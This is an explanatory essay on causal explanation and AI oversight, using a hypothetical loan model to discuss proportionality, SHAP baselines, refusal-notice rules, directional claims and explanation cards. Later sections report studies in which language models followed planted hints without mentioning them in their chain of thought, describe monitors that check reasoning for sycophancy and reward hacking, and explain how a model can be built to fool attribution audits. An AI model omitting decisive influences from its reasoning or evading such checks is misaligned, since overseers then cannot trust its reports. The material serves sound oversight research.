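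Woodward then argues that combining distinct causes loses information. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling. A model that combines colour and tickling into one variable cannot represent this difference.

Both replies work against "red, or food, or tickling", but Blanchard's is weaker against the version that includes the background conditions. The specificity principle penalises a description only for lumping distinct causes together. An applicant has exactly one combination of income, debt and accounts, so the combinations that score below 35 exclude one another, as shades of red do, and the principle doesn't penalise grouping them. Blanchard could still object that "one of the combinations below 35" leaves out that a smaller debt alone would have changed the result. That objection would stop this description from ranking above "debt above 12,500",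 but it wouldn't rank it below.

Woodward's reply deals with this version better, because any income can occur with any debt and any number of accounts. The three are therefore distinct variables, which a good explanation should keep separate. But then the full scoring rule seems preferable to "debt above 12,500", since it represents more of what the refusal depends on, and we are back to the worry about too much detail.

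To justify leaving detail out, Woodward introduces *conditional irrelevance*. A set of variables Y is irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on another set X, if three things are true:

- some interventions on X would change E;
- some interventions on Y would change E;
- once interventions have fixed X, no further change to Y that is consistent with those values of X would change E.

The exact shade of the target is irrelevant in this sense once we know whether the target is red. Likewise, the positions of a gas's molecules make almost no difference to its pressure once we know its temperature and volume. A detail that is irrelevant to one effect may still matter to another.

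This allows an explainer to leave details out but gives no reason to prefer doing so. Woodward claims only that citing red is no worse than giving the exact shade along with a rule for which shades cause pecking. Blanchard is inclined to think it is better, but doesn't argue the point. The replies therefore explain fairly well what is wrong with vague descriptions and why an explainer may ignore shades of red. They do not establish that moderately detailed explanations are better than complete ones, as many of their defenders had hoped.

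### The right description of Ana's debt

Given Ana's current income and accounts, the model refuses her at any debt above 12,500 and approves her only if she owes nothing. The table applies the tests to four descriptions.

| "The model refused Ana because of …" | … rather than referring her | … rather than approving her |
|---|---|---|
| "her debt of 15,000" | Too fine: it would have refused her at 14,000 too | Too fine: no smaller debt above zero would have brought approval either |
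| "her debt of more than 12,500" | Fits | Misleading: at 12,000 it would have referred her, not approved her |
| "her having any debt at all" | Too vague: at 5,000 it would have referred her | Fits |
| "her poor finances" | Too vague | Too vague |

The exact figure has the same problem as "scarlet". It is false if it implies that any other debt would have brought a referral. The explanation "15,000 rather than 5,000" is true, but an officer could not tell from it that the debt would have been low enough at 12,000 but not at 13,000.

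"Poor finances" fails mainly because it also covers factors the model does not use, such as low savings and missed payments. An officer who looked into them would waste time, and this is the fault that Blanchard's specificity principle identifies. The phrase also covers Ana's income and accounts. A change to either could have brought a referral, but the phrase doesn't indicate how large a change she needed.

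"More than 12,500" is the right description of Ana's debt when the officer expected a referral. If her income and accounts stay the same, whether the model refuses her depends only on whether her debt is above 12,500. If the officer expected an approval, the relevant threshold is zero. Between the two thresholds the model refers her, so an officer who cares about all three outcomes needs to know both.

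An explanation can also give the exact figure and the rule separately. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. Discussions of proportionality usually assume that one phrase, such as "its weighing more than 20 pounds", must convey both what happened and how the effect depends on the cause. Hitchcock prefers to state the weight, and then the rule that the picture falls if it weighs more than 20 pounds. The weight can then help answer questions with other thresholds, such as whether he can lift the picture. Woodward agrees that this format captures the dependence equally well.

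For Ana, the explanation would read, "She owed 15,000. With her income and accounts, the model refuses above 12,500 and approves only at zero." This answers both officers' questions and shows that she was 2,500 above the refusal threshold. It seems better than either threshold alone when the screen's designer cannot know which outcome the officer expected.

The thresholds apply only to applicants with Ana's income and number of accounts. For anyone with at least one account, the model refuses when the debt exceeds

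10 + (I − 35) / A

in thousands, where I is income and A is the number of accounts. If Ana had one account the limit would be 15,000, and if she had four it would be 11,250. An officer who took 12,500 for a general policy of the bank would mispredict some decisions in both directions.

### Causal descriptions as lossy compression

People often use such approximate rules knowingly. "Smoking causes lung cancer" leaves out how much someone smokes, for how long and with how much tar, all of which affect the risk. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, compare this to *lossy compression*, which simplifies a description by discarding some information. Reducing a smoker's exact history to "smokes" loses information about their cancer risk, whereas replacing "scarlet" with "red" loses nothing that matters to the pigeon's pecking. They argue that Woodward's proportionality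 cannot recommend a simplification that loses relevant information, as the smoking one does.

To measure the loss, they use a formula by Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, based on *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a cause V with values vⱼ and an effect E with values eᵢ, it can be written as

Info(V, E) = Σⱼ p(do(vⱼ)) Σᵢ p(eᵢ | do(vⱼ)) × log₂ [p(eᵢ | do(vⱼ)) / p(eᵢ)]

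Here p(do(vⱼ)) is the probability that an intervention sets the cause to vⱼ, p(eᵢ | do(vⱼ)) is the probability of the effect eᵢ when it does, and p(eᵢ) is the average probability of eᵢ over all the interventions. The result, in bits, is zero if setting the cause reveals nothing about the effect. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

In a hypothetical example, 16 loan applicants each earn 40,000. Eight have one account and eight have two, and the debts in each group are 2, 6, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 thousand. The model refuses seven applicants and refers the other nine. If an intervention is equally likely to produce any of these 16 cases, the formula gives the following results.

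| What the description distinguishes | Number of values | Information about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact debt and number of accounts | 16 | 0.99 bits |
| Exact debt | 8 | 0.86 bits |
| Whether the debt is above 12,500 | 2 | 0.72 bits |
| Whether the combination scores below 35 | 2 | 0.99 bits |

"Refused above 12,500" keeps nearly three quarters of the information while cutting 16 values to two. It is wrong about one applicant, who owes 14,000 but has only one account and so gets a referral. An officer could accept that error when estimating next month's refusals, but not when reviewing that applicant's case.

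The last row shows that the measure does not solve Franklin-Hall's problem, because the nearly empty description is as short as any and loses nothing. Kinney and Lombrozo avoid this result by comparing only descriptions of the same kind of thing at different levels of detail, such as smoking, smoking high-tar cigarettes, and smoking high-tar Marlboros. Someone must therefore choose sensible candidates before the formula can rank them.

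How much information loss to accept depends on how much the information matters to the person using it. Suppose Marlboros were slightly more likely to cause cancer than other brands. Someone who wants to avoid cancer would stop smoking either way, so knowing the brand would not help them avoid it. Remembering and using details also takes effort, and people have a limited cognitive budget, so the details they choose to track can reveal their priorities. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, consider the claim that living in a neighbourhood with many families with children increases bicycle purchases. A speaker who specifies an *affluent* neighbourhood of that kind may be showing that affluence matters to how they think about society.

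When Kinney and Lombrozo wrote their commentary on Woodward, they knew of no study that had directly tested whether people compress general causal claims in this way. They have since run several. *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression* reports two experiments in which people's ratings of shorter and longer causal claims depended on how much information the shorter one lost, whether it described a cause more coarsely or left out a background condition. *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2023) reports three studies with 1,391 participants, who preferred more compressed causal models when everything else was equal and also tolerated some loss of information.

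These results concern which descriptions people prefer, and an overseer might prefer a short explanation that causes mistakes. Kinney and Lombrozo allow for this in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), where they argue that the best trade-off depends on how valuable the information is to a particular person in a particular context. In his response to their commentary, Woodward finds the proposal mostly plausible but doubts that any single standard for such trade-offs is correct for everyone. His doubt is less of a problem in oversight, where the task largely determines which mistakes are serious.

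### Explanatory depth in AI

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, uses Woodward's theory to grade explanations of AI systems. (XAI is short for "explainable AI".) On this account, an explanation of an output needs a generalization G that relates the inputs of the system b to its outputs. G must match the system, within a chosen margin of error ε, on the actual input X₁ and on at least one other input X₂ that leads to a different output:

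G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε, G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, and b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂)

A single counterfactual does not meet this definition, because it contains no generalization. Buijsman gives the example of a window broken by a baseball. The window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but someone who did not know about gravity would learn very little from this. Similarly, one image classifier mislabelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "If the shovel had been red, the label would have been right" is true, but it does not show when the error will recur.

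Buijsman thinks that a single counterfactual seems explanatory when it suggests a rule. A loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have brought approval will probably infer a general relation between income and borrowing. That inference may be wrong, especially since modern systems often respond irregularly to their inputs.

By Buijsman's criteria, an explanation is deeper if its generalization uses more abstract variables, has a broader scope or is more accurate. "The model would have referred Ana if she had owed 12,000" covers one imagined case. "The model refuses anyone with her income and accounts who owes more than 12,500" has a broader scope and is just as accurate. "The model refuses anyone who owes more than 12,500" is broader still, but it is wrong about some applicants. The criteria alone do not determine whether the extra scope is worth those errors. The criteria also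 do not obviously exclude "the model refuses every combination that scores below 35", which is abstract, covers everyone and is never wrong.

Buijsman's later chapter, *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), makes related criticisms of existing tools. Rules that explain individual outputs often cover only cases with the same output, when they should also show how the output changes. The tools also give users no way to specify a foil.

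## Naming the factors that counted

An overseer who asks why a system made a decision may get only a list of factors. For a model that works on figures like Ana's, developers can produce the list by *attribution*, which scores each part of the input by its share in the output, and then list the parts with the highest scores. A language model can also name factors itself, in reasoning it writes before answering. Either kind of list can be accurate and still leave out something that would have changed the decision.

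### Dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP, a popular attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to split a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case in question and its output for a *baseline* case. The share of input i is its *Shapley value*:

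φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in output when input i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

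The calculation starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change from switching that input, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose the loan officer's software uses Ben as the baseline for Ana. They earn the same, so switching income never changes the score, and only the order of switching debt and accounts matters.

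| Order of switching | Score at each stage | Change from debt | Change from accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then accounts | 60 → 20 → 30 | −40 | +10 |
| Accounts, then debt | 60 → 50 → 30 | −20 | −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | | −30 | 0 |

Debt gets −30, and accounts and income each get 0. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two scores, which is 30 points for Ben and Ana. The software would name only debt, if we ignore the minus sign, which shows direction.

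The model used Ana's accounts and income even though both get zero. It would have referred her if she had had one fewer account, and it would have approved her if she had earned 70,000. Accounts get zero because their effect is +10 in one order and −10 in the other, and income gets zero because Ben earns the same as Ana.

### The baseline as an unstated foil

A different baseline gives a different list. The table below explains the same refusal three times.

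| Baseline applicant | Baseline's outcome | Income | Debt | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | approved, 60 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Same as Ana, but with an income of 70,000 | approved, 60 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as Ana, but with one account | referred, 35 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Each row is a correct answer to the question "Why did Ana score lower than this applicant?" The baseline is the foil, and an officer who sees only "debt" on a screen cannot tell which baseline was used. Software often uses the average of each input. The foil is then an average applicant who may not resemble any real person, and whose outcome the officer may not know.

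The choice also matters with real loans. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trained a model to predict default, using records of 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. They then simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 23%. When they compared four refused applicants with the average, SHAP ranked loan size as the most important factor for all four. One had asked for $28,000, about $16,000 more than average.

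They then replaced the average with the value expected for an approved applicant who was otherwise similar. By that standard, the $28,000 request was only $123 too high, but the applicant's income was $32,568 too low. Loan size disappeared from the explanations of all four refusals, and low income became the main reason. This second comparison used counterfactual explanations, but SHAP also needs a baseline, so its explanations could shift in the same way. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think the right baseline depends on who is asking. An average might suit an investor deciding whether to fund the loan, while the applicant may learn more from a comparison with similar people.

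### Large weights that change nothing

Attribution methods usually explain a score, but an overseer usually has to deal with a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with an invented system that has three on-off features, all of them on. Its score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

and it decides "yes" if the score is 1 or more. With all three features on, the score is 22. If the baseline has all three off, the Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃.

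The third feature, A₃, has the largest weight, but it cannot affect the decision because it adds points only when the score has already passed the threshold. Switching it off leaves a score of 2, which is still a "yes". If the first two features are both off, the score is 0 with or without A₃. An overseer who checked the features in order of weight would start with A₃, the only one that makes no difference to the decision.

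Calculating the Shapley values for the decision itself, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, correctly gives the third feature zero and the others 0.5 each, but these values still don't show which changes would reverse the decision. A system with the score A₁ × A₂ has the same three values, yet switching off either A₁ or A₂ changes its answer, while the first system's answer changes only if both are switched off. In another example, a feature with a weight of zero could reverse the decision by itself, because its effects cancelled out across the different orders in which features can be added.

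One of the Lending Club refusals shows the same ambiguity. When only loan size and income could vary, each got a weight of 0.5, and changing either one to the average would have been enough to get the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then made the lender stricter, lowering the risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant would now have needed both changes, but each weight stayed at 0.5.

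Ana's list of factors also depends on what counts as the decision. With Ben as the baseline, if the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, debt gets 1 and accounts get 0. If the output is 1 for anything short of approval, debt and accounts get 0.5 each. The officer's foil therefore enters the calculation a second time, through the outcome that the software measures. The equal weights don't show that neither of Ben's figures would have got Ana approved without the other.

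Fernández-Loría and colleagues say this is not a criticism of attribution, because its inventors designed it to explain predictions, not decisions. Attribution also has a practical weakness. When there are many inputs, the number of possible orders is so large that SHAP has to sample them, and its results can vary between runs. In their example, a simulated advertiser used Facebook "Likes" to find people over 50 and selected a 34-year-old. Five runs of SHAP on that decision produced five different lists of the top three pages, and only Paul McCartney's page was on all of them. The lists agreed when SHAP used eight times as many samples.

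Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to a single prediction that a patient had diabetes. One ranked a measure of family history highest, while SHAP ranked blood glucose highest.

### Refusal notices under Regulation B

In a refusal notice, an American lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, confirms this in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on Regulation B, the lending rule.

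The commentary is much stricter about which factors go on the list. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If "age of automobile" was one, for example, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit. The lender does not have to give a set number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

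A lender still has to decide which reasons were the principal ones, and the commentary describes two methods for lenders that use scoring systems. Both pick out the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, using either the average of applicants who only just passed or the average of all applicants. The lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

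These comparisons can pick out different factors. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for debt. If people who just passed averaged 14 and 20, her larger shortfall is in debt. If all applicants averaged 22 and 21, it is in income. The comment does not require the lender to reveal which comparison it made, so an applicant who reads "income" does not know whether the foil was a borderline pass or a typical applicant. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. In the model that refused Ana, the effect of an account depends on her debt, so the lender would first need a way to divide the total score among the factors.

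The permission to leave out the direction still stands. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers other topics, namely disparate impact (neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. It took effect on 21 July. In May 2025 the agency had also withdrawn a 2022 circular about refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Creditors must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less guidance on how to do so when they use AI models.

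### Factors in a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. If a model assessing Ana writes "the applicant has considerable debt", it has named a factor without any attribution method, but debt may or may not have influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model names the factors that influenced its answer by adding one whose effect they can measure. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) traces the test to 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues.

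*Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model gave the same answer earlier, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and a statement that someone obtained the answer through unauthorized access. Another has no wording to notice, because the target answer is always option A. For any one question, all six hints point to the same wrong answer, so differences between them cannot come from some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

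In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in about 25% of the cases where it had used them, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. An overseer who relied on the models' reasoning to list every factor would usually have missed the decisive one.

Those models are now old, and the percentages depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* uses more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues did, and warns that this may make models more likely to follow a hint and more likely to mention it. The 2026 study of preference cues found that faithfulness also varies with where a cue appears and how the prompt delivers it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a model needed several steps to exploit a hint, it generally wrote them out. The omissions are therefore most worrying for simple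 influences, such as a professor's opinion, which a model can follow without visible reasoning.

If a model switches its answer and mentions the hint, it has named a factor that probably made the difference. The switch could also be chance, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. If the model switches without mentioning the hint, its list of factors was incomplete.

A mention alone does not show that the professor's opinion affected the answer. The model may mention the opinion only to reject it, or might have chosen the same answer without it. A model that mentioned everything in its prompt would get a perfect score on the test, but its overseer would not learn which factors mattered. In practice, an overseer also normally sees only one run and has no second version of the question to compare it with. If the prompt includes a professor's opinion and the reasoning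 does not mention it, the overseer cannot tell whether the model ignored the opinion or followed it without saying so.

### Fine and coarse factors

Someone who reads a chain of thought must also decide how specific a factor to look for. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read other models' reasoning and judge whether a given factor, which the user describes in the prompt, was at work. For *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the user can ask a fine-grained question, such as whether one specific appeal to authority moved the model towards answer B, or a coarse-grained one, such as whether the model was sycophantic under outside pressure.

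The monitor must answer "Applied" or "Not Applied", and a factor that the model only mentions or recognizes counts as "Not Applied". This standard is stricter than the planted-hint test's. The fine version also requires more than the factor's name, because it specifies which answer the appeal favoured.

Yan and colleagues tested monitors on 15,971 pieces of reasoning. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of "Applied" cases it caught by the share of "Not Applied" cases it cleared. The best general-purpose language model averaged 68 out of 100 on fine factors, equivalent to being right about 83% of the time on both kinds of case. The best average for such a model on coarse factors was 55, equivalent to about 74%. OwlSight scored 70 on fine factors and 67 on coarse ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that fully specifying a factor makes the job closer to pattern matching, which general-purpose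 models do well.

Scores varied considerably around the averages. On sycophancy, Grok 4.6 scored 76 with the fine factors and 35 with the coarse ones. But on reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11 with the fine factors and 58 with the coarse ones. So a finer description is not always easier to check. Yan and colleagues also took the label from the reasoning itself when the final output could not settle whether a factor had applied. In those cases, a high score shows that a monitor reads the reasoning well, but not that the reasoning included everything that influenced the model.

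An overseer reviewing one answer needs the specific factor. "The model relied on the professor's claim that the answer is B" identifies a claim to check, whereas "the model was sycophantic" leaves the overseer to search for it. The broad factor is more useful to someone reviewing thousands of answers to see whether sycophancy is increasing, because no particular professor will appear in many of them. Overseers can easily count specific findings under a broad heading later, but they can't recover the professor's claim from a count of sycophantic answers.

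### What an overseer can do with a name

Naming a factor without describing its effect is most useful when the factor should not have counted at all. If an overseer learns that a lender's model used an applicant's religion, they have found a fault, even if they don't know which way religion pushed the score or whether it changed the outcome. The same is true if an automatic grader used a student's name. Named factors can also reveal a pattern across many decisions. For example, if the number of refusals that list length of residence as a factor suddenly rises, a safety officer knows where to look.

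This works only if the forbidden factor appears on the list, and a dishonest developer can keep it off. SHAP and a similar method called LIME probe a model with artificial inputs, some of which resemble no real person. A developer can build a system that discriminates only when the input looks realistic. The attributions then make the protected characteristic look unimportant, even though it determined every real decision.

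Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE that avoids artificial inputs. It takes the few inputs that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases that are most similar on those inputs alone, and tests whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case in question. If the explanation has named the wrong factors, the prediction should be poor. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report that AXE detected this kind of deception every time. But an input can predict a decision without the model using it. Where postcodes closely track ethnicity, for example, ethnicity may predict the outputs of a model that was given only postcodes. An auditor would want to know about that too, but it would need a different remedy.

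Naming the factors helps less with the other tasks. An officer who knows that the model uses debt knows which figure to look at on the next application, but not what the model will do with it. An officer deciding whether to intervene can at least use the name to choose which record to verify. Suppose the officer checks Ana's debt and finds that she owes 13,000, not 15,000. The model would still have refused her at 13,000, but it would have referred her at 12,000. An officer who has been told only that debt was a factor can't tell whether a correction is large enough to change the decision.

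## Saying which way a factor pushed

A directional claim, such as "Ana's accounts lowered her score", corrects an officer who had seen only a list of factors and assumed she had too few accounts. But "lowered" can mean at least three things, and an officer who picks the wrong meaning may believe the opposite of the truth.

### Three readings of a direction

A directional claim attaches a plus or a minus sign to a factor. The sign may describe any of the following:

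- *Contribution against a baseline*: whether the factor accounts for a rise or a fall from a baseline applicant's score to this applicant's. SHAP's signs have this meaning.
- *Local effect*: whether this applicant's score would go up or down if the factor increased slightly and nothing else changed. In a smooth model this is the sign of the slope.
- *General rule*: whether more of the factor always pushes the score the same way, or at least never the opposite way, for every applicant.

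*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the first two with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The second has a much larger local effect, since each extra unit invested adds 10 to the prediction, compared with 1.05 for the first. But if someone has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second only 10,000, compared with investing nothing.

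Both signs are positive there, but in the loan model they can differ. The table compares Ana with a baseline applicant who earns 50,000, owes 1,000 and has one account. That applicant scores 59, so the model refers the case to a person.

| Factor | Contribution to Ana's score | Local effect for Ana | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +1 per thousand earned | More always raises the score |
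| Debt | −21 | −2 per thousand owed | More never raises the score |
| Accounts | +2 | −5 per account | None |

Only debt has the same sign throughout. Income has a negative contribution because Ana earns less than the baseline applicant, although earning more would help her. Most officers would interpret that correctly because they already know how lenders treat income, but they would lack that knowledge for an unfamiliar factor.

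The SHAP value for accounts is more misleading. Ana has one more account than the baseline applicant. The extra account would add nine points at the baseline applicant's level of debt, but it takes off five at Ana's, and SHAP averages the two effects to get +2. An officer who read the +2 as a point in Ana's favour would miss that closing one account would have got her a referral.

The sign can also depend on which output the software explains. With the same baseline, the model refuses only when all three of Ana's figures are used, because any two leave the score at 35 or more. If the software explains the refusal instead of the score, each figure gets a third of the responsibility, so the accounts now count against her. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) proves that such reversals can occur between a model's score and the probability or yes-or-no decision calculated from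 it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend stating the assumptions behind an attribution, including the baseline, when reporting it.

Contributions and local effects can also disagree in neural networks and other sufficiently flexible models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and which give a factor that interacts with no others the same attribution it would get if it were the model's only factor. It proves that, for models this flexible, these attributions cannot guarantee a better-than-random answer to whether raising a factor would raise the output. An attribution depends partly on how the model behaves near the baseline, so a factor can have the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite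 ways when it changes near the applicant's values.

That is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections. In one test, they used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it would. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. The researchers advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model itself. Ana's officer could enter one account instead of two and compare the outputs.

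### When a factor changes direction

There is no general rule for accounts because their effect on the score depends on debt. An extra account changes the score by 10 − D points, where D is the debt in thousands, so by −5 for Ana and +5 for Ben. An officer who had learned from Ben's case that accounts raise the score would expect a third account to raise Ana's score from 30 to 35 and lead to a referral, but it would lower her score to 25.

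Debt never raises the score, but it has no effect on an applicant without accounts. An applicant with Ana's income and no accounts scores 40 whether she owes nothing or 500,000. A bank would surely want to know this, and the explanation "debt lowers the score" leaves it out.

An explanation that gives the correct direction can also suggest a useless remedy. Having fewer accounts would have raised Ana's score, but never enough for approval. Following two correct directions together can also be worse than following one. Either less debt or fewer accounts alone would raise Ana's score, so an officer might advise her to pay off everything and close both accounts. She would then score 40, whereas if she paid off the debt and kept the accounts, she would score 60 and get the loan.

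### Monotonicity and stability

A direction carries over to every other case if the model is *monotonic* in that factor. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, give the standard definition. A model f is monotonically increasing in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z)

for every δ > 0, every z and every combination x of the other inputs. The other inputs stay fixed, so the definition does not imply that people with more of z score higher on average.

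The loan model is monotonic in income and in debt, but not in accounts. The three readings are consistent where a model is monotonic. If more of a factor never lowers the score, the factor cannot make a negative contribution for an applicant who has more of it than a single baseline applicant.

A model can penalise a factor that everyone expects it to reward. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and their score on the law school admission test. Among students who scored 15 on the test, the network predicted that those with a grade average of 2.7 were more likely to pass than those with 3.5. The data included few students with some combinations of grades and scores, and the network had probably fitted chance patterns among them. Wang and Gupta also trained a simpler type of model that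 was constrained never to penalise better grades or test scores. Its accuracy on new students was 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for both the network and the same type of model without the constraint. They warn that such a constraint may reduce measured accuracy when the data are biased, because a model that reproduces the bias then scores higher.

If a model is not monotonic, a direction may still hold for similar cases. *Stability* describes how far it holds. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of one output *informative* if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases more than the output alone does. An explanation meets this definition even if it does so only for cases very close to the original.

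Common explanations fail even this easy test when the model could be arbitrarily complex. Suppose a score rises in a straight line, except for ripples too small to matter. The score rises overall, but its slope at a given point may be negative. The slope is informative only if there is a limit on how fast it can change. Similarly, SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

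In the loan model, the effect of an account depends only on how much the applicant owes, changing by one point for each thousand. An officer who knew that the effect could not change faster than this could infer from Ana's −5 that accounts lower the score of everyone who owes more than 10,000 but less than 20,000. Without such a limit, the officer could draw a conclusion only about Ana. A bank's real model may well change gradually enough to allow such inferences, but a single signed number does not show whether it does.

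### Explanation Cards

In October 2026, much the same group proposed a remedy in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). They want providers to attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation supports.

Günther and colleagues start from what people naturally read into a counterfactual. Suppose a bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also qualify, which is monotonicity again, though only along one path. She also assumes that the advice will still hold if other things change, such as her being two years older, which Günther and colleagues call *stability of the counterfactual*. She may also suppose that similar applicants could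 succeed by making the same change, which they call *stability around the input*.

A complex model can violate all three assumptions. Günther and colleagues show this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict whether people have a high income. Increasing working hours produced the favourable prediction, but increasing them further reversed it. They also prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, and that assuming monotonicity alone does not make it informative.

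Their sample card is for an applicant whom a decision tree refused a loan for having no savings. It advises saving 100 Deutschmarks, and says any larger amount would also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes to housing or other loans would make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. The card also says that applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 marks would get the same advice. An overseer might well ask why opening a checking account should put the loan at risk, a question the bare counterfactual would not have prompted.

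The card for SHAP addresses direction more explicitly. Among 50 patients similar to one heart patient, the SHAP value for age rose with age, so a doctor might conclude that the model considers older patients to be at higher risk. But when Günther and colleagues raised only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell. A chart for age alone leaves out the SHAP values of the other factors, which can also change with age. The proposed card adds a band showing how much predictions change when only age varies. If the band is very wide, the doctor should not read a direction from the chart.

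A card could give Ana a better target than "owe 12,500 or less". If she owed exactly 12,500, she would be on the threshold, and a slightly lower income or one more account would mean a refusal. A debt of 10,000 is a much safer target. At or below that amount, accounts cannot lower the score, so the model refuses nobody who earns at least 35,000.

Such regions are easy to extract from a decision tree, because its branches are explicit limits on the inputs, but they are harder to establish for other models. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out how people interpret explanations and whether the cards prevent mistakes.

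### What a direction adds for an overseer

The clearest benefit is that overseers can spot a factor that pushes the wrong way. Richard Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft, describes a case in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, written for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real because hospitals had admitted patients with asthma immediately. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could send those patients home.

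A list that only named asthma as a factor would probably have reassured doctors, because they expect asthma to matter. The direction of its effect revealed the problem, but only to people who knew what the model was for. Caruana says in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal (NCMJ) that such patterns are true in the data but wrong for the intended use.

An overseer can still miss a reversal that affects only some cases. "Better grades raise the score" was a fair summary of the law school network, but it would have hidden the students for whom better grades lowered the score. To find them, someone has to vary the grades at many test scores.

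Knowing which way a factor pushed helps an overseer predict decisions by comparing cases. If the officer knows that the model's score never rises with debt, they can predict that an applicant who matches Ana but owes more will score no higher than she did and will also be refused. They can't predict what the model will do with someone who owes less. Someone repairing a model can see from a wrong direction what to correct, and may be able to impose the right one in training, as Wang and Gupta did.

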